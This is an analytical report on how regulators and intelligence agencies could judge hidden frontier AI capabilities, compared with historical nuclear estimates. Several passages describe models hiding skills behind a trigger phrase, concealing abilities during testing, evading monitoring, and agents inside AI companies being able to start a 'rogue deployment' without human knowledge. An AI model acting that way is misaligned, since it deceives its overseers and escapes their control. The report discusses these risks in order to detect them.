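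Developers can also remove an ability, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. A company might do this openly as a safety measure, but one trying to stay below a legal threshold could do it secretly, then restore the skill with a short round of further training. It could also train a model to hide a skill unless the user enters a particular phrase. Testers who have the model's weights can often recover a hidden ability by training the model on a few examples. If the model improves much faster than one learning the skill from scratch, it probably had the ability already.

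### During a run and after it

A domestic regulator with access to checkpoints could test a model during training. Early in pre-training, short questions work best, because the raw model is poor at following instructions or using tools. To measure how well it could work as an agent, testers would have to give a copy some quick post-training. Even then, they might underestimate how capable the model would be after the developer's full post-training.

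Time is a serious constraint on testing a model during training. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, partly because people have to check whether the model cheated. In a 29-day run, a thorough test of a checkpoint from the halfway point might not finish until the last day. A regulator would probably have to run quick automatic tests on every checkpoint and use the slower ones only when scores jump suddenly.

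Reinforcement learning is easier to follow, because the developer's training software scores every attempt. A regulator could see from the logs how the success rate on each kind of task rises from day to day. A series of checkpoints would also help reveal hidden ability. If a model was good at hacking in March and bad at it in April, the developer may have removed the skill, later training may have damaged it, or the model may be concealing it. The regulator could then question the staff and train both versions further.

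Tests of a finished model are more realistic, but outside testers still get limited access. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's online interface before the model's release in September, and used five tasks. It wanted to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and didn't assess the model's alignment. METR wrote the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied the model's unedited reasoning and a version without the usual restrictions. METR still concluded that an ordinary pre-release test can't establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

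The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would provide some of that access. Under the U.S. Senate text, the testing programme would be classified, and its testers would have to be as skilled as sophisticated attackers at getting round a model's safeguards. Together with the power to demand weights and training details, such testing would let officials investigate most causes of a misleadingly low score. A finished model would still need retesting, since better tools or a larger budget could reveal abilities that nobody found before release.

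### Testing a foreign model

If a foreign developer publishes a model's weights, government testers can remove its safeguards, retrain it and test it in secret for months. But they don't automatically get the earlier checkpoints, the training logs or anyone to interview.

A model available only as an online service is harder to test. The developer can see the questions, so testers may have to replace any secret ones they use. METR won't run its private tasks on an open model unless the company hosting it agrees to keep no data, and a government could hardly rely on such a promise from a rival's leading AI company. The service may also block requests, limit spending or quietly send suspected testers to a weaker model. Even if governments agreed to test each other's models, making sure that the right model was being tested would be one of the main difficulties, according to Scher and Thiergart.

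UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights, and the way it was hosted limited them to a small selection of tests. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, so the estimate had a wider margin of error than those for the other models.

Most of the best open models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is also a rough guide to how far behind Chinese developers are. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32% on the browser test, while GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking in June, scored 24%. But UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 significantly below the best American models.

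Any such estimate depends on the tests used. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months, but DeepSeek's own choice of tests would have reduced it to two. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a model two months behind the leader can handle tasks about two-thirds as long as the leader can, while a model eight months behind can handle tasks only about a fifth as long.

These comparisons also cover only released models. If Moonshot kept its next model for internal use, the measured gap would grow each month even if the company had caught up with its American competitors.

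## What can be learned from how a model is used and what it produces?

Developers choose when to release a model, so release dates are a poor guide to the capabilities they have internally. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI began training an internal model that was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). By 1 September, the unfinished model was working on famous mathematics problems. Astra reached the public that same week, so judging OpenAI by its newest product would have underestimated its capabilities.

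A developer may keep a model in house for months to test its safety, or because a government has asked it to. Serving customers also uses chips, and a model that speeds up research may be more valuable to its developer for that research than for the revenue it would bring in.

Internal use of a model can also be dangerous before its release. In spring 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some private data on how staff used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. The companies cooperated voluntarily, so a government would need a law to guarantee itself the same access every time.

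### Signs of heavy internal use

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. Several would help an assessor, though a worrying result on any of them could have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What it might mean | Innocent explanation | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing goes to internal inference | Agents are doing much of the research | The company is testing products or generating training data | A regulator with the usage records |
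| Computing takes a larger share of research spending | AI is replacing researchers | The company is buying chips ahead of need | A regulator, and sometimes investors |
| The company employs fewer researchers | AI is replacing them | Rivals have hired them away | Almost anyone, from public profiles |
| Agents can take major actions without approval | Managers trust the agents' judgement | Managers are in a hurry | A regulator |
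| The company suddenly becomes secretive | It has something new to protect | Competition or export rules | Almost anyone |
| Training pauses | The model has alarmed its developer | Engineers are fixing a security problem | A regulator, or anyone if the company announces it |

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the more sensitive measures to governments in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would show whether AI research was becoming more automated, but not which company to inspect.

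OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (each is eight hours of an agent running) for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in August. But running time doesn't measure useful work, since an agent that repeats the same mistake for eight hours also adds a workday to the count.

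Routine records may be more reliable because nobody has much reason to fake them. For example, OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in a main internal channel for technical help, and one support team has stopped holding office hours. A regulator could ask for such records, but a foreign intelligence service would probably need a source on the staff.

Pauses are also easier to see from inside the company. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing went to other models, so satellite images or power readings would have shown the data centres almost as busy as before.

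### Automated research as an early warning

If superintelligence comes from AI improving AI, agents should be doing a growing share of AI research before it arrives. Growth in that share is therefore one of the few signs in how models are used that could give advance warning.

In November OpenAI reported that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks (the time a person would need) that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results varied by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex inference coding tasks, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

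The figures show that agents do a lot of useful work at OpenAI. They don't show that AI does nearly half of the company's research, because they include only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. The mix of tasks also changed, which can raise the average success rate by itself. Suppose researchers delegated only those two types of work, and checks on training runs rose from 20% of the tasks to 60%. Overall success would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents hadn't improved at either. If researchers instead delegated harder tasks as the agents got better, the average could understate the agents' improvement.

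Finishing a single task is also much easier than finishing a project. An agent with a 46% chance of success at each step would complete five steps in a row only about 2% of the time, assuming the steps were independent. In practice a person would step in when something went wrong, so the agents are useful even though they still need people.

A higher success rate also does not establish that progress is self-accelerating, which requires each generation of models to speed up work on the next by enough that the pace keeps rising. If agents instantly did the work that takes up 46% of researchers' working time, the remaining 54% would limit the speed-up to about 1.9 times. Waiting for chips to run experiments would reduce it further.

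Whether humans or agents supply the ideas may matter more than the success rate. The staff OpenAI interviewed said that the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra came from humans, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pre-training GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticised the agents' research judgement. If agents began to supply most of the important ideas, an assessor should worry even if the success rate were still 46%.

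Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, which Anthropic thinks is also too high. METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because people are bad at judging such things.

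Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would be hard to convert into a rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. Anthropic's reasoning seems to imply that they would have to work roughly 40 times as fast. An assessor who accepted the fivefold guess would have to act much sooner than one who accepted the fortyfold figure.

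It is better to measure how fast the models improve. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic doing this, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. They estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on a benchmark index since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

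If progress ran at 1.9 times the old pace, a government counting on three years' warning would have about 19 months. An assessor can't tell from a single measurement whether the pace jumped once or is still rising, so they would have to repeat the measurement every few months.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but the private version of the same report added that it was "plausible" that it had, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). A domestic regulator could demand the private version, while a foreign government would start with the more reassuring public one.

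### The Navier–Stokes proof

Scientific results can reveal something about a model that outsiders have never tested. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof took them 88 hours, and Astra took another 17 to write and check it in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* confirms that the agents ran on a model the public couldn't use.

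This would be enough for an assessor to be sure that OpenAI had an unreleased system with extraordinary mathematical ability. The proof would reveal much less about the system's breadth, because mathematics is one of the few fields where a computer can check the answers. OpenAI's agents also tried the other open Millennium Prize problems, but the company moved them to Navier–Stokes when that problem looked more promising, so their failure to solve the others isn't informative either.

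OpenAI's researchers also made some important choices. They picked the problems, told separate groups of agents to try to prove or disprove that flows stay smooth, and used Codex to pass the best insights between groups. They started after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium Prize problems.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had been working on a closely related problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work, and that the proofs differ significantly. OpenAI couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. If an unpublished human idea had reached the model that way, the proof would be weaker evidence of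 the model's originality. An assessor would have to search the training data to find out whether one had.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which is far too much for most university departments but trivial for a government. An observer watching the data centre's power use would also have little chance of noticing the work. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. Even if the model used a trillion parameters for each token, generating the tokens would take about 2.6 × 10^23 operations, less than 1/3,000 of Epoch's highest estimate of the computation used to train Astra. Reading files and messages would add to this, but the work would still be hard to notice.

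The hardest question is how much of the achievement is due to the model's ability and how much to the number of copies. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for one person working full time. A large institute might also have solved the problem with that much coordinated effort. But nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents had already settled a version of the same question, for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. That is at most two and a half years of full-time work for one person, so the number of copies can't fully explain the achievement.

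A regulator could test how much a model's ability depends on the number of agents working together by giving new problems to groups of one, ten, a hundred and a thousand agents. If a single agent did nearly as well as a thousand, anyone who stole the weights could use most of the ability. If only the largest groups succeeded, limiting the owner's chips would be a more effective precaution.

### The attack on HAWK

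A digital signature lets a computer confirm who sent a message. HAWK was a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers, and its team included researchers at Leiden University, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It had withstood two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found an attack that roughly halved HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work to recover a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break.

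This result is less spectacular than the Navier–Stokes proof but in some ways more worrying. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One researcher, who wasn't an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography, supervised a team of agents, mostly by giving advice on project management. Many organisations could afford to try this on dozens of other schemes.

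The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack on HAWK needed no fundamentally new mathematics; the model applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Green found the result impressive but not superintelligent. On this view, the attack shows that experts had missed some discoveries they could have made with existing tools, and that AI can now search for these cheaply. Before treating a new result as superhuman, an assessor should therefore ask how hard people had tried to find it. Far more mathematicians had attempted Navier–Stokes, for example, than had studied HAWK.

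Mythos Preview also improved attacks on weakened versions of several other ciphers, so its skill extended beyond one lucky find. But all of these results were in cryptography, so an assessor would need separate evidence about its abilities in other fields.

One of those other projects shows why a lack of results is weak evidence. Anthropic asked the model to improve the best attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first the model reported that there was nothing easy to find. The researcher told it to look for new ideas and later encouraged it again, and within days it had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. A less persistent researcher might have concluded that the model couldn't improve the attacks.

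Two researchers spent nearly a month checking the AES result before they were confident in it, though the model had found it in a week. Some results turn out to be wrong. In October, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Counting a developer's announcements would therefore be a poor way to measure its progress.

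### Revenue, productivity and patents

Economic data cover much more than mathematics and cryptography, but they are slow and indirect. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. He finds that much of this apparent acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year, has become a larger part of the total. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year.

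For example, one company might have revenue of $10 billion that grows 3.5-fold every year, and another might have $1 billion that grows tenfold. Their combined revenue would grow 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate changed.

Revenue also depends on what customers can buy. A model that its developer keeps for research earns nothing directly, and it might even reduce sales if it uses chips that would otherwise serve customers. An unexplained capacity shortage at a company that had just bought many more chips could therefore be more informative than record sales. Falling prices are a poor signal too, since ordinary efficiency gains and competition also lower them.

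National productivity figures would show even less at first. If AI made all 5,000 employees of one company ten times as productive, that would be like adding 45,000 workers to an American workforce of more than 160 million. Statisticians would not notice an increase of about 0.03%. Computers were common in American offices for years before productivity growth clearly picked up in the mid-1990s.

A burst of patents in unrelated fields would be better evidence of breadth. But patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after the first filing. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in that time. American applicants who don't file abroad can also ask the patent office not to publish until it grants the patent, and the US government can order that an invention be kept secret.

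### Results that a government would hide

A company seeking customers and investors has good reason to announce a famous proof within days, as OpenAI did, but even then the model has the ability before the announcement. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, weeks before the public heard of it, and shared its findings with the US government before publishing them.

A government project would have the opposite incentive. If its system broke a cipher that a rival's armed forces used, announcing the result would destroy most of its value. The project would be just as secretive about a new weapon design or a plan for disabling a power grid. These results would alarm other governments most, so a foreign intelligence service can't be reassured when none are announced. The project might still publish some pure mathematics for prestige, which would make its system look narrower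 than it was.

Cryptographers have kept such secrets for a long time. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, but the agency didn't reveal this until 1997. Academic researchers independently discovered the same ideas within a few years of GCHQ's work.

Defensive measures are harder to hide. If a country suddenly replaced a cipher that everyone thought was sound, foreign cryptographers would ask what it had found. Similarly, in the 1970s, some people suspected a back door in a new American encryption standard because its design included unexplained choices. Outsiders noticed these choices immediately but took about fifteen years to understand them. Around 1990, academic cryptographers published a powerful method of attack and discovered that the standard resisted it unusually well. Its designers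 had known about the method all along.

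## How well have intelligence agencies judged comparable programmes?

Intelligence agencies have spent about eighty years estimating the progress of weapons programmes that foreign governments wanted to hide. Historians can now compare some of those estimates with what the programmes had achieved. The best-known cases are mostly failures, partly because governments rarely hold inquiries into correct estimates. Agencies look more accurate in studies that score large numbers of routine forecasts.

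### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, CIA analysts who knew nothing about the test wrote that mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified records. President Truman announced the test three days later.

In October 1946, with very little evidence, the analysts first estimated that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that their estimates then became more precise but less accurate. By July 1948, the CIA was telling Truman in its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that mid-1950 was the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 the most probable.

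These dates depended mainly on how much uranium the analysts thought the Soviet Union could get. Pre-war geological surveys had found no high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain had taken control of supplies elsewhere. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium. The analysts concluded that the Soviet project was short of uranium and assumed that it would otherwise progress at about the American pace.

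They had good evidence that the project was much larger than this. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a factory in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. No other industry needed so much calcium of that purity. Wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's production figures, and shipping papers later showed three rail wagons of calcium leaving for a uranium plant near Moscow.

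That much calcium could have produced up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the analysts believed the Soviet Union had only 514 tons of uranium oxide, which would have lasted about seven months at that rate. In June 1947 they decided that "a project of this size cannot be supported by the estimated reserves", and that the Soviet Union had at most a small experimental reactor. In fact, Soviet miners were already working deposits of poor but usable ore in the Urals that Western analysts didn't know about.

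Steury doesn't blame Soviet deception. The geological data looked like hard science, and most of the analysts were scientists, who may have been less used to weighing reports from agents. They also failed to allow for Soviet advantages that the Americans never had. Soviet physicists knew that a bomb would work, had German specialists to help them, and had spies inside the Manhattan Project. Burr writes that the spying saved them a year or two. The CIA still believed in July 1950 that spying had not helped them, months after a British court jailed the physicist Klaus Fuchs for passing on the secrets.

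Soviet atomic energy also got too little attention. None of the roughly 80 estimates that the CIA's analytical office wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt specifically with it.

The United States learned of the test through a separate Air Force programme. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters. The detection system had been operating routinely only since that spring, and this was its 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. Further flights, rainwater samples and tests by separate laboratories established that somebody had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August.

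The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency's estimate for the first Soviet atomic bomb had been wrong by only "a few months". That was roughly true of the earliest possible date, but the most probable date was wrong by almost four years. The agency's correction, *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), also began by comparing the test with the earliest date, which shows how an agency that gives two dates can later judge itself by the more flattering one.

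The Air Force then made the opposite mistake. In October 1949 its intelligence staff estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951.

### Iraq before and after 1991

American estimates of Iraq's weapons also went from too low to too high. Before the 1991 Gulf War, officials underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. After the war, inspectors found that Iraqi engineers had been enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned as inefficient. Few foreign analysts had expected anyone to revive it.

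That surprise influenced later judgements. Laurence Silberman, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the intelligence failure, said the agencies "operated on presumptions or assumptions based on what they had seen in 1991", according to the Sun Journal.

In October 2002 the agencies issued a joint National Intelligence Estimate. Its *Key Judgments* (2002) stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade unless stopped. Much of the nuclear case rested on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories relied heavily on an Iraqi defector whom the CIA had not questioned and who was later found to have invented the story.

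The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. It thought the tubes were much more likely to be for artillery rockets and did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department, which had the government's leading centrifuge experts, also doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges, but thought other evidence showed that the programme was restarting. The document included these dissents, but most agencies supported the main nuclear judgement. None of the printed dissents disputed that Iraq had chemical weapons.

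UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By March 2003 they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States and its allies invaded. After the war, American searchers found no active nuclear weapons programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The WMD Commission (2005) concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements. It blamed poor collection, serious analytical errors, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions.

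The agencies' treatment of deception made this mistake hard to correct. They admitted lacking specific information on many parts of Iraq's programmes, but believed they were seeing only a portion because Iraq was hiding the rest. This was a reasonable belief after 1991. But analysts who expect a government to hide its weapons won't change their minds when they see an empty warehouse. An analyst who believed that China had a secret superintelligence project could likewise dismiss a mediocre Chinese model as a decoy.

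The commission acknowledged that the agencies had succeeded in Libya during the same period. American and British intelligence had infiltrated the smuggling network that supplied Libya's nuclear programme. In October 2003, officials searched a ship bound for Libya and found thousands of centrifuge parts. Libya renounced the programme two months later and let inspectors in, so the agencies could compare their estimates with the actual equipment.

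### Iran in 2025

Inspectors were already in Iran in 2025, so few people disputed how much enriched uranium it had. In May the IAEA reported about 409 kg enriched to 60%, enough for roughly nine bombs if Iran enriched it further. The dispute was over whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb.

In March, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, claiming that Iranian scientists had made concrete progress on components for a bomb. Trump said that he didn't care what Gabbard had told Congress and that Iran had been very close to having a weapon. On 20 June Gabbard wrote that Iran could produce one "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish the assembly. American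 bombers struck Iran's enrichment sites two days later.

Gabbard's two statements are compatible, because a country can be a few weeks from a bomb without intending to build one. Trump and Gabbard may have disagreed less about the facts than about how close to a bomb Iran should be allowed to get. The attacks make it almost impossible to tell whether the American estimate was right, since nobody can know what Iran's leaders would have decided without them. After Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in July, outsiders were no longer sure even where the uranium was.

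An intelligence service watching a foreign AI project would face the same uncertainty about the decisions of the project's leaders, and it would have no inspectors to measure the project's progress.

### DeepSeek-R1

The nearest precedent in AI is DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released on 20 January 2025 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day as investors wondered whether AI developers needed so many chips. The intelligence agencies' estimates from before the release remain classified, so the public can't tell whether the agencies were as surprised as investors.

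The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* reports that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek, and infers that intelligence agencies had not warned them what the company had achieved. But it also cites reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot in autumn 2024, so parts of the government knew about the company.

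Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's AI adviser, gave a calmer account in March 2025 in the podcast episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. He said the White House had been watching DeepSeek since about November 2023, and that V3, the model underlying R1, deserved more attention than R1 because it showed real progress in efficiency. Buchanan had helped design the export controls that R1 seemed to discredit, so he had a reason to play down the surprise. But the dates support him on V3, because DeepSeek had published that model in December 2024, a month before the market fell, with a technical paper giving its size and claimed training cost.

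American officials had also received a fairly accurate forecast. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told National Security Council staff and others that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up about five months later, according to The Washington Times (2025). Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said nobody there had expected the first company to catch up to be Chinese, and she called it a "jarring moment" for the US government too.

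The officials who followed AI most closely therefore probably knew about DeepSeek and had a reasonable idea of how long OpenAI's lead would last. More senior officials seem not to have understood what this meant until the stock market fell. That is a less serious failure than missing a nuclear programme, but the result could be similar if only senior officials can order a response.

Many people overestimated how much a shortage of chips would slow Chinese AI developers, just as many had overestimated how much a shortage of good ore would slow the Soviet bomb project. Export controls were supposed to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek bought most of the chips it used while selling them to China was still legal. The controls began to have a real effect only in October 2023. Both shortages were real. DeepSeek's founder called the lack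 of chips the company's main obstacle, and poor ore did slow the Soviet project.

The Soviet Union and China also both benefited from other countries' work. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent AI progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If that is right, an analyst who looks only at a Chinese developer's own chips and research will tend to underestimate its progress, as the CIA underestimated Soviet progress when it ignored Soviet spying.

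### How often are analysts right?

Four famous cases can't show how accurate intelligence agencies usually are. That requires a record of every forecast, including the routine ones. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in their internal reports, such as a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then recorded what had happened.

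The study measured two kinds of accuracy. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match what happens. If an analyst gives 100 events a 75% chance and 75 of them occur, those forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. If 40% of all events occur, an analyst who gives every event a 40% chance would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, and the forecasts would be useless to a government because they wouldn't show which events were more likely.

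The Canadian analysts did well on both measures. Their forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average squared error was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for someone who always forecast the overall frequency of events. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes. Those of the best experts in an earlier study of political forecasting by the psychologist Philip Tetlock explained about 20%, though on different questions.

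The analysts were mainly too cautious. Events they considered likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. On average, their probabilities were about 13 percentage points from the actual frequencies. Mandel and Barnes reduced this to less than 5 points by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90%. They chose the correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably work less well on new ones. They warn other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own record.

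These results leave out the vaguest forecasts. About 16% of the original forecasts had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". Of those with numbers, about 20% were too imprecise to tell clearly whether they had come true. Mandel and Barnes estimated that including either group would have raised the average error only to 0.09 or 0.10. But a forecast that a project is "approaching superintelligence" would probably belong in the second group, because people disagree about what the word means.

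Mandel and Barnes found that discrimination was better on easier questions but still good on harder ones. Forecasters can score well on easy questions, for example by predicting that a government won't fall in a given year, since most don't. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes then studied a further 3,622 forecasts, of which they could score 2,013. The analysts had used words such as "likely", which the researchers converted to numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the researchers found no support for the idea that this was mainly because the topics were easy.

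Training and practice also seem to help. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports on a forecasting tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Those who were trained in probability and worked in teams that shared information tended to do better. The participants knew more about politics than the general public but were not a sample of working intelligence analysts.

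Although 94% of the 1,514 Canadian forecasts were on the right side of 50%, about 90 were on the wrong side, and just one such mistake could be disastrous for a government. The forecasts also covered about a year at most, while the CIA's 1946 estimate of the Soviet bomb covered up to seven. This difference matters less for a single training run, which might last only a few months.

A bigger difference is that the Canadian analysts were specialists forecasting familiar kinds of political event, and their results don't show that they could have forecast a new technology. Forecasters have sometimes done badly on AI. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt arranged for a group of them to predict the best AI score on a difficult mathematics test a year later. They expected about 13%, and the actual score was 50%. Those forecasters were good at probability, but they had little experience of AI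 progress to learn from.

### Would the same methods work for superintelligence?

The Air Force's filters worked because an atomic explosion scatters particles in proportions that nothing in nature produces. Nobody disputed what counted as an atomic bomb, either. A panel that included Robert Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush reviewed the evidence and agreed that the Soviet Union had exploded one. A panel of AI researchers could examine a foreign model, agree on everything it could do, and still disagree about whether it was superintelligent.

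AI has rough equivalents for most of the evidence that nuclear analysts used.

| Nuclear evidence | Nearest equivalent in AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive debris from a test | A famous problem solved, a cipher broken, or traces of an unusually skilful cyberattack | Each shows only some abilities, and a project can avoid producing any in public |
| Supplies of uranium ore | Supplies of chips | The number of chips needed keeps falling |
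| Purchases of pure calcium or centrifuge parts | Purchases of specialised memory and networking equipment | Ordinary data centres need them too |
| Inspectors' measurements of enriched uranium | Tests of the model itself | The foreign government has to allow them, unless the developer publishes the model |

A cyberattack is probably the closest equivalent to radioactive debris, because the victim can examine the evidence without the attacker's permission. If investigators found that an intruder had used dozens of unknown software flaws in a few hours, they might reasonably suspect a very capable AI. But a large team of human hackers could have collected the flaws over several years. A cautious government could keep its best system off foreign networks, whereas in 1949 no country could reliably test a bomb without an explosion.

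The warning might come too late in any case. In 1949, nearly three weeks passed between the first radioactive sample from the Soviet Union's first bomb test and Truman's announcement. The delay did little harm because the Soviet Union still needed years to build an arsenal. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that an AI breakthrough could leave rivals much less time. A new algorithm would be a technical shortcut like Iraq's electromagnets, but it would require no unusual equipment that inspectors could find.

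The article also gives an example of the opposite error, in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The aluminium tubes are a close historical parallel because they also had an ordinary use, which some specialists recognised at the time.

In other respects AI is easier to watch than a nuclear programme. By March 1948, CIA officers reported that they could no longer learn anything useful about Soviet science. Analysts traced German scientists in the Soviet Union through their censored letters home and a shared post office box in Moscow. DeepSeek, by contrast, published V3's weights and training details, and private analysts were writing about the company before most officials had heard of it.

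Commercial pressure explains much of this openness. Buchanan noted in a ChinaTalk interview that AI comes almost entirely from private companies, whereas governments paid for nuclear weapons and space technology. Companies need customers, who want to try the product. The advantage this openness gives intelligence agencies would shrink if a government took over its country's leading developers.

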